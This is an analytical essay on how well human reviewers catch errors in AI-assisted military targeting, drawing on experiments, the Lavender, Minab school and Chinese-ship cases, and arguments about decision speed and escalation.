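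A more realistic experiment had the opposite result. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

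The experiment shows which source people prefer, not whether they catch mistakes. If only 40% of the strikes recommended by each source were justified, and participants approved 70% of the officers' recommendations and 60% of the algorithm's, they would be averse to the algorithm and still approve far too many of its strikes. Participants reading a few scenarios are also less tired, and under less pressure to produce targets, than the officers in Gaza who reportedly approved some targets within seconds.

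The two results may also differ because the participants faced different kinds of question. Holbrook's students had to remember a fact they were unsure of, while the Israeli participants had to decide whether a strike justified its harm. People may well accept a machine's help in identifying something but resist its help in judging whether harm is justified. If so, a commander's staff should expect reviewers to defer too much to the machine when identifying targets and to be too reluctant to use its help when weighing civilian harm. The same reviewer could make both errors during one strike.

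### Advice that comes too soon

The timing of an AI's advice may matter as much as who reads it. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 volunteers with an average age of 24 watched the view from a drone in virtual reality and pressed a button to say whether each object was a target. An AI colored the sight red for a target or blue for a non-target. One version of the AI gave faster but less accurate advice than the other.

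When the AI was right, the volunteers were right 87.1% of the time with the fast version and 90.3% with the slow one. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% and 61.1% respectively. Baker and colleagues explain that the delay gave people time to form their own impression first, so wrong advice made them hesitate instead of complying. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the AI's speed and accuracy together, so the delay may not have caused the difference.

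They also combined individual answers in a computer simulation to see whether more reviewers would help. Teams of eight reached only about 74% accuracy when the fast AI misled them, because its wrong answers pushed everyone toward the same mistakes. With the slow AI they reached 100%, which looks too high. If eight people are each right 61% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a simple majority vote is right about 73% of the time. The way the simulation weighted quick and slow responses probably explains much of the perfect score.

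The warning about shared errors still applies. Adding officers can shorten a queue, but eight officers who all see the software's answer first do not provide eight independent checks. The study's proposed safeguard, which combines people's answers with recordings of their brain activity, is a long way from use in a headquarters. It would be much simpler to have one of the eight look at the imagery before seeing the software's answer.

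### When the reviewer cannot follow the reasoning

A reviewer whose only information comes from the AI can judge only whether its answer looks reasonable. Such a reviewer approves plausible errors and rejects good ideas that look strange.

An essay in War on the Rocks takes this problem to its extreme, arguing that as AI becomes more strategically creative, its plans become harder to understand, until commanders are carrying out strategies they do not understand. A staff that rejected every surprising plan would then lose most of the AI's advantage, but accepting all of them would mean giving up review. The sensible course is to test surprising plans in simulation when there is time, and otherwise to judge the AI on its record.

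A reviewer also cannot correct what never appears on the screen, as Annett and Giordano pointed out. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, gives the example of a screen full of possible targets when the aircraft overhead are almost out of fuel. The software marks one building, and the other options drop out of consideration. The override formula does not account for such omissions because it counts only the answers the AI gives. The West Point experiment did not test for them either, because participants always saw the aircraft themselves before any advice arrived.

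Designers usually respond to opacity by adding explanations. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such patterns do not establish causation. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made people as willing to accept information from the software as from an officer. That helps when the software is right, but a good explanation would also have to make people less willing to accept wrong advice, and the experiment showed only greater willingness overall.

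### Kahn's objection to the loop

These findings support a broader complaint by Lauren Kahn, who worked on both aircraft experiments. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. Putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make the machine safer, and it can further burden people already under stress.

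Her example is the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter. When a catapult launches it from a carrier, the flight computer sets its angle, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots are to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft but does not control it during the launch.

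In terms of the formula, the computer is right so often that almost any human correction would spoil a good launch. The Navy knows this because catapult launches are very similar and a failure is obvious at once. Choices of targets in a city are less alike, and mistakes are not always immediately obvious. The example shows that human control does not always improve the outcome, but it supports removing that control only where a force has comparable evidence of the machine's reliability.

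In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". A robot's control system has a real loop, because information flows from the sensors to the operator and instructions flow back. Software that recommends a decision has no such return path, so the phrase does not specify what the reviewer sees, when they can intervene, or whether intervening has any effect. They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are.

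Rules can encourage this. The European Union's data protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, which gives organizations an incentive to include a person in name only. A military rule that requires approval but sets no standard for it creates a similar incentive. Wilson and colleagues also cite the researcher Ben Green's conclusion that no empirical evidence shows that human oversight improves algorithmic decisions. That conclusion is too sweeping, since people did improve on the AI in the bird experiment, but it is a fair criticism of forces that require review without measuring it.

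### Remedies for over-reliance

Training is the easiest remedy for armed forces to adopt, and the cadets' results are encouraging but inconclusive. Kahn thinks armed forces are better placed than companies to manage over-reliance, because they can test systems thoroughly and dictate how their people train and work. But if standing orders require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues point out, the organization causes the resulting mistakes, and training individuals to be skeptical will not prevent them.

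Another common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The students in the drone-strike simulation did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more if they had seen the robot's answer first, but neither that experiment nor the aircraft studies included a group that saw the advice first. Baker's volunteers did better with slow advice, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the delay. Recording a first judgment does let investigators see later how often the AI changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

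Showing the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying a confidence level, but the cadets responded sensibly to a plain statement of how much testing the adviser had been through. Such a description of the whole system may be easier to use than a percentage attached to each answer.

Confidence levels could be more valuable for deciding which answers a person reviews. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 identifications and gets 900 right. It is confident in 800, with 776 correct, and unsure of 200, with 124 correct. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct answers would lower accuracy to 86% by checking all 1,000, but raise it to about 92.6% by checking only the 200 doubtful ones. This works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. A good decoy would make it confident and wrong, so the force would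 still need to check a random sample of the confident answers and every strike where a mistake would be especially harmful.

Experiments give some support for dividing the work this way. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI working together did better, compared with both people alone and the better of person or AI alone, when each handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the earlier set had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence. A staff might have software check fuel, ranges and timing while officers choose the objective and decide what risk to accept, instead of having both produce a complete answer and then arguing over which to use.

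CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint an officer to promote understanding of AI and report problems, keep records of system flaws and user mistakes, and share performance data with analysts. Nobody has yet shown that these measures reduce over-reliance, but they would give a unit data to estimate how often its reviewers catch errors and how often they create them. Exercises are the best place to collect this data, because in war the unit may never learn which answers were right.

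### Will commanders lose their skill?

Even a remedy that works today could fail if reviewers gradually lose the ability to judge. The reviewer who raised an AI's accuracy from 90% to 90.5% did so by catching half of its errors. If years of reliance reduced that share to 30% and nothing else changed, the pair's accuracy would fall to 88.5%, which is worse than the AI alone.

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) makes the fullest case for this concern. It starts from what Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Commanders develop this ability by repeatedly making decisions under uncertainty. If software makes most routine decisions, younger officers get less of that practice and may be unable to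 take over when the software fails or encounters a new situation.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that armed forces using similar AI systems could come to share the same blind spots. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper which concluded that heavy use of language models can make people's reasoning more alike. This would seriously harm a command staff, because an officer who has learned to reason like the model is unlikely to notice what the model has missed. An opponent with access to a similar model might also find the staff easier to predict.

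The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is poor. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat say that people in demanding operational settings accept 60 to 80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. Holbrook's students come close to that range, but the West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer in only about 8% of the trials with wrong advice. A high acceptance rate on one day also does not show that anyone's skill has declined. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, far too short to detect such a decline. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates cannot establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

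The effect could even be the opposite for some officers. AI helped novice planners at the Army's Command and General Staff College make deeper use of doctrine. An officer who can fight fifty simulated battles against software in a month may also get more practice than an earlier generation got in years. The effect probably depends largely on whether the officer makes the decisions and the software critiques them, or the reverse.

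An army could test this by having some of its staff courses plan with AI for a year and others without it, then giving both groups unfamiliar problems with the software switched off. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat wouldn't wait for such evidence before having commanders write down the reasoning behind their decisions, assign people to challenge the AI's recommendations, and keep the means to work without it. Regular practice without the software is the easiest of these to justify, because a staff could lose its network even if using AI doesn't erode its skills.

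## What happened to human review in Gaza and Iran

Nobody counts how many mistakes reviewers catch in war, but reporters have traced roughly where human review failed in three cases where people made the final decision. Israeli officers approved targets that the Lavender system had marked in Gaza. American forces struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and later nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials, and neither military has published the records behind its decisions.

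### Lavender and the 20-second check

*'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the main account of the targeting software of the same name. The software classed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior members, and marked them and their homes for possible air strikes. According to Common Dreams, Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

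The officers told him that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer recalled normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to confirm that the person was male. The 20 seconds is one officer's description of their own routine, though later coverage often treats it as typical of the whole army.

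According to the same passage, officers knew that the software made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Checking the target's sex catches very few such errors. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women. The check removes the ten women and leaves 90 errors among 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

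The 10% figure is the share of people who were wrongly marked, so it leaves out civilians who died beside a correctly identified militant. It also does not show how many people the army bombed by mistake. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked, but the army did not strike everyone on the list. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites reports of strikes on "thousands" of targets.

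According to Nover, the army did not deny that Lavender exists. It replied that the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, Sumability's summary of CNN's coverage, reports that the army also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes. The claim that people decide is compatible with the officers' account, since an officer authorized each bombing. The two sides disagree about whether the review was careful, and the army's reported replies include no review times.

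If the officers are right, the enemy did not force them to work this quickly. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, but officers reviewing a list of names have more time. Spending five minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 3,100 hours, or 13 officers working eight-hour shifts for a month. Spending an hour on each name would take about 154 officers the same month. A suspect may be at a known address only briefly, which limits the time for ordering the strike, but officers can check who the suspect is beforehand.

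Before the war, a senior Israeli officer had described human review as an obstacle. *The Human-Machine Team*, published in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", proposed a machine that could generate thousands of targets in the heat of war, removing the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving them. Abraham identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, according to the excerpt in AllSides (2024). Software can find targets faster without weakening anyone's judgment, but in the officers' account, the approval bottleneck disappeared when people stopped examining the evidence.

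### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Focus, *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The evidence of American responsibility is strong. A preliminary military inquiry reached that conclusion within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported. Munitions experts found that fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war is known to operate the missile, as Just Security points out. By July the Trump administration still had not directly accepted blame, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*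 (2026). Trump told Fox News that month that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible," but he also suggested, without evidence, that an image of missile fragments could be AI-generated.

The likely cause is an uncorrected database entry. In 2013 the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard were part of one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. Two people briefed on the inquiry told CNN, in a story carried by KSL (2026), that Central Command later produced the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information.

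Reviewers were supposed to confirm that the site was still a military target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a fixed site chosen in advance. Military lawyers scrutinize the target list, and people check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Anyone who notices an anomaly can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for the Minab site. Under this procedure, the reviewers probably had hours or days, but they had to divide that time among the 1,000 or so targets of the first day.

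CNN's sources gave a more damaging account in July. Three said senior officers had received messages warning that the target intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Two said the commanders went ahead for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If that is right, the warning system worked and the commanders overruled its warnings. Giving reviewers more time would have helped only if a commander had been willing to drop or delay targets that nobody had rechecked.

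There may also have been too few people to review targets. Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody on that team checked the Minab site. TribLIVE reported that Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, denied that only one person did this work but gave no other number. If checking a target takes an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in 12.5 working days, while one person would need 125.

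### Did Maven cause the strike?

People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven draws on more than 150 sources and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, also blamed the people who built the target list. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school. That is plausible if someone has instructed the system to run those checks. However, Maven was in use during the campaign, and no published account shows that it flagged the school.

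Bloomberg's sources and Palantir could both be right, because the software could have contributed to the strike without picking the school. If staff believed that Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, the lack of a warning would have looked like confirmation that it was current, and they would have had less reason to check for themselves. This would be automation bias, but the mistaken belief may have come from poor training or documentation. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the role of AI, because the officials Bloomberg cited listed reliance on AI alongside old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

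In CNN's account, as reported by The New Arab, the warnings about old data appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform. The published summaries don't establish how that platform was connected to Maven, or whether the staff who trusted Maven also saw the warnings. One group of officers may have known the data was old while another assumed that software had checked it.

### An inquiry without published findings

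Cohen reports that the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. These covered basic questions, such as what the missiles had hit. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. Another CNN source said that both could have been done at the same time.

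The general reportedly submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it. The official said the failures went back years and needed further study. CNN's other sources complained that only a handful of officers could see the interviews, although commanders still launching strikes might have learned from them. Bloomberg's findings came from officials involved in an internal review. The Pentagon had not released that review by September 20, when Erfan wrote about it, so there was still no published official finding about Maven's role.

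*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that Palantir had upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This should help if the reviewers did not know the data was old, provided the software can also reach notes in separate systems, like the one from 2019. It will help much less if commanders saw the warnings and dismissed them. To prevent that, the military could block any target with old imagery until a named person has checked it, and record who waives the rule.

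### A false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on September 18, 2026, that the United States had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, after an intelligence report concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

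The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the findings in the standard intelligence report format and circulated them.

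At least two checks should have stopped this. The analyst should have compared the chatbot's answer with the evidence about the cargo, and the officials who received the report should have asked how anyone knew what was on board. The second check was harder because the report's familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence, as Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. CNN also found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

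Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation, when they examined the intelligence behind the report. Keating writes that it is not known exactly how they found it. It is also unclear what made them look, or how long they had between receiving the report and preparing to board. Human review prevented the boarding because somebody went back to the sources, though aircraft had already taken off by then. An official who only reread the finished report would probably have found nothing wrong.

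CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and ynet adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so officials have neither confirmed nor disputed the account. The widely quoted claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Boarding the ship could have led to fighting only if China had responded with force.

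Keating may be right that the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias, but the published accounts do not establish whether the analyst was rushed, checked anything, or knew enough about nuclear components to doubt the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford University, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers," who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where it came from. Requiring every report to mark the claims a model produced and link them to the original documents would directly address the second problem.

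### The September hearing

Two days before CNN's story about the ship, witnesses told Congress that human approval of a machine's recommendations may not be enough to ensure manual control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026). Judging by the article's headline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, the critics' main concern was speed.

Defenders of current practice can point to Admiral Cooper's promise that people will make the final decisions, and to Pentagon principles, reported by Schuler, that require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. In another defense, Albergotti suggests that better use of AI might have saved the school.

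The critics' worry about speed fits Lavender better than Minab, where the database had been wrong for about ten years. The defenders are right that people made the decisions, but that does not answer the critics' doubt that a person's approval is enough. Albergotti's defense is stronger, but it would need evidence that AI tools find outdated entries in practice and that commanders act on the warnings.

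The cases also show the limits of a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation to guarantee at least five seconds for human review. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes a hypothetical naval intelligence officer who has time to read the software's 94% confidence score but not to ask about the other 6%. The officer in Gaza took four times the proposed minimum and still learned almost nothing about the target. The Minab reviewers probably had far longer. The proposal would let commanders require more time where there are many civilians, but specifying which evidence the reviewer has to open may matter more.

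### Older failures and missing error rates

Stale data and overconfident analysts existed long before AI. People built the Minab target list over decades, and an analyst can misread a manifest without using a chatbot. AI may have made these failures worse by supplying more names than officers properly examined in Gaza, by giving staff false reassurance before the Minab strike, and by making a guess about a cargo look like a finished report.

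This evidence doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers the rate of mistakes per strike. Lavender's reported error rate was 10%, but there is no equivalent figure for officers who picked targets by hand. Minab was the one known wrong target among roughly 1,000 on the first day, or 0.1%, but the true rate could be higher because other mistakes may have gone unreported. There is also no comparable figure for the same campaign without Maven.

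Publicity also skews which cases are known. A strike that kills more than a hundred children and a near-clash with China both become news. If software had removed ten schools from the target list before the war, probably nobody outside the military would have heard about it. The three cases can therefore show how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

A lower error rate may not mean fewer wrong strikes. If a force without AI strikes 500 targets and gets 2% wrong, it makes 10 mistakes. If AI cuts the rate to 1.5% but lets the force strike 1,000 targets, the force makes 15. Albergotti, who is fairly optimistic about the technology, raises the same concern about deadly errors at scale.

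### Records that could identify the cause

Four kinds of record would help investigators separate a lack of time from bad data or a faulty model.

| Record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| When each reviewer opened a file, what they read and when they approved it | Whether they lacked time or did not use the time they had |
| The date and source of each item of intelligence, with any warnings and the name of whoever dismissed them | Whether the data was wrong and who knew |
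| The software's version, inputs, output and stated confidence | Whether the model made the error or repeated one in its data |
| The targets that reviewers rejected, and why | How many errors review caught and how many sound targets it removed |

For Minab, the record of warnings matters most. If it shows that a commander saw the alert about this site and dismissed it, the commander's decision explains the strike, whatever the software did. If no alert about the site reached anyone, investigators could run Maven again, once with the old data and once with the 2019 note and current imagery added. If Maven recommended a strike in the second run, that would suggest that the model was at fault. If it dropped the school as a target or flagged it, the fault would lie mainly with the data.

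To test the effect of review time, investigators could also give similar files to reviewers who do not know the outcome, allowing some 20 seconds and others 20 minutes. If the reviewers with more time caught many more errors, lack of time was part of the problem. If both groups approved the same bad targets, reviewers probably needed other evidence or permission to reject targets.

Independent analysts with access to the full intelligence could provide the missing comparison of error rates for Lavender by checking a random sample of the people it marked and a similar sample that officers had chosen by hand. The ship case would be easier to investigate, because the chat log and the intelligence about the manifest should show whether the chatbot's answer contradicted its evidence or added something the evidence didn't cover.

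A random audit of the first day's strikes on Iran could also be small. If auditors checked 300 targets and found none wrong, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Cohen reports that about two dozen Democratic senators have already asked the Pentagon for its findings on Minab and see no justification for withholding an unclassified account. That account could include how many targets carried a warning about old intelligence on February 28, and how many of those targets commanders approved without another check.

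## Whether faster decisions produce a military advantage

Deciding faster gives a force an advantage only if it changes what the opponent can do, however well the force reviews its targets. The argument that it does usually goes back to John Boyd, the Air Force colonel who developed the OODA loop.

### Boyd's argument and its conditions

Suppose one force needs 10 minutes to observe, orient, decide and act, and its opponent needs 30. By the time the opponent acts on what it first saw, the faster force has acted twice and is about to act again. The opponent's attack lands on an empty position, and its next report is out of date. After several rounds, the slower force's commanders may stop trusting their own information about the battle.

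Boyd drew partly on air combat in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86, but the F-86 gave its pilot a wider view and had hydraulic controls, which made it quicker to switch between maneuvers. Boyd thought this helped explain why American pilots won so many fights. They were also better trained on average, so their record does not show how much the faster switching helped.

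A 2020 essay from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, gives the common modern version of the argument. It predicts "an overwhelming advantage" for the side that deploys many autonomous systems and completes the loop at machine speed. Boyd's own theory was less simple, and his 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation" is mainly about how people form a mental picture of the world and when they have to discard it. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a book on Boyd, argues that treating the loop as a race neglects orientation. If a force misreads the situation, going through the loop faster will lead it to make more mistakes in the same amount of time.

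The benefit of a faster decision also depends on how quickly forces can act on it. If tanks need two hours to reach a river crossing, saving nine minutes on the staff's decision gets them there only nine minutes sooner.

For faster decisions to produce an advantage, the opponent must also depend on timely decisions. A fighter pilot does, and so does an army trying to move its reserves to the right place, but infantry dug in behind a minefield can hold the same ground for weeks on old information.

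Jim Storr, a former British Army officer, objects to the loop model itself because a headquarters plans tomorrow's attack while today's is still under way, so there may be no single cycle to shorten. His criticism is fair for a large staff but matters less for a duel between two aircraft or between a drone and a gun.

### A thousand approvals and two hundred bombs

The number of targets a force can strike in a day depends on its scarcest resource. If its staff can approve 1,000 targets but it has munitions, aircraft or verified intelligence for only 200, it can strike only 200. The table shows a hypothetical force that first uses AI to speed up approval and then also improves its intelligence.

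| Daily capacity | Before AI | Faster approval | Faster approval and better intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Targets with verified intelligence | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Aircraft available, in strikes | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Munitions | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| **Targets struck** | **200** | **200** | **300** |

Making approval five times faster adds nothing here. Better intelligence adds 100 strikes, and then the force runs short of munitions.

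Stockpiles impose a further limit. Suppose the force starts with 6,000 weapons and receives 50 more a day. At 1,000 strikes a day the weapons run out in just over six days, while at 200 a day they last 40 days. By day 40 the force has made 8,000 strikes either way. Speed moves the strikes earlier, which is very valuable if it destroys missile launchers before they fire but much less valuable if the targets are factories.

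*The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) reports that the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran. At one missile per target, that would cover less than a day of strikes at the opening day's pace, so most of the campaign had to rely on other weapons.

Spare approval capacity still has some value, because a staff that can examine 1,000 targets may find the best 200, but a fast staff with limited munitions depends heavily on how the targets are ranked. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are important. Picking 200 at random would include about 20 of them, and software that ranked 60 of them in its top 200 would triple that. But if the enemy puts out 150 decoys that outrank every real target, only 50 of the top 200 places are left for real targets. If important targets are as common in those 50 places as they were in the original 200, the force hits 15 of them, slightly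 fewer than the 17 it would hit by picking at random from all 1,150.

### What the Iran campaign achieved

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports Admiral Cooper's claim that American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. The strikes also killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei on the first day. These results are substantial, and AI probably made some of them happen sooner.

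*Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists President Trump's broader aims, which ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. About a month into the war, American sources told Reuters that a third of Iran's missile arsenal was gone and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried. Iran had 2,500 to 6,000 ballistic missiles before the war. If those shares applied to that stockpile and the second third was all unusable, about 830 to 2,000 missiles would remain, minus any that Iran had fired.

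The political result looks worse. A preliminary peace deal was in place by mid-June, but in July *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) argued that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace." *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterm elections.

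By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted." Faster approval could not have helped much then, because the force had few worthwhile targets left to approve. Iran also does not fit Boyd's third condition well. It can keep shipping out of the strait without reacting faster than Central Command, as long as it survives and makes each voyage seem too risky to a tanker's owner.

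Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory." This is a reasonable criticism of how officials described the campaign, but the outcome does not show that speed was useless. The United States might have done worse without it, and air strikes may have been unable to achieve Trump's aims at any pace. O'Connor's headline is also harsher on AI than the article, in which former officials say the systems largely performed as programmed.

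### When an extra strike costs more than it gains

Critics argue that surplus speed can do harm as well as go to waste, partly because of what the software shows a commander. Talbert, the US Army Reserve officer who warns that options can drop off the screen, also says AI recommendations can lead to strikes a commander might otherwise have skipped. A target can rank highly because the software gives it a high confidence score and an aircraft is nearby, even if destroying it would do little for the war's objective.

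*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) separates the question of whether a force could lawfully strike a target from whether it should. British targeting doctrine assigns the first question to a legal adviser and the second to a policy adviser. No fixed rule can settle the second, because a lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, split a coalition, or drive away the force's local informants.

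These losses can outweigh a large gain in tempo. Suppose a disputed strike leads an ally to close an air base that supports 50 strikes a day. After four days, the force has lost 200 strikes, as many as the force in the table carries out in a day. After a disaster like the one in Minab, the diplomatic damage may last much longer.

Summers believes that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments must remain human. Talbert would have one person find a target and another authorize the attack. The authorizing officer would have to state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment, and questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it. He would relax some of these rules in missile defense, where a ship's survival depends on seconds.

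Neither writer measures how often speed has produced an unwise strike. Their examples are plausible, but whether speed does harm depends on how a force uses the time it saves. A staff that finishes its calculations in an hour instead of a day could spend the other 23 hours deciding whether to strike at all. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI can speed up those errors if it only copies existing tasks, and that a force that never assesses its strikes afterwards cannot tell whether its tools help.

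### RAND's game of thinking machines

Faster decisions could also start or widen a war that neither side wants. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American research organization RAND, explored this risk through a wargame set in a future East Asia where China was dominant, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game's central question was whether machine-speed decisions can lead to machine-speed escalation.

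In the Sasakawa essay's account of the moves, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States then launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States next held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

Next, China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft and other forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full missile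 attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. After the first deaths, she said, "it was a different game." The low stakes of attacking machines seem to have helped both sides drift toward an attack on people.

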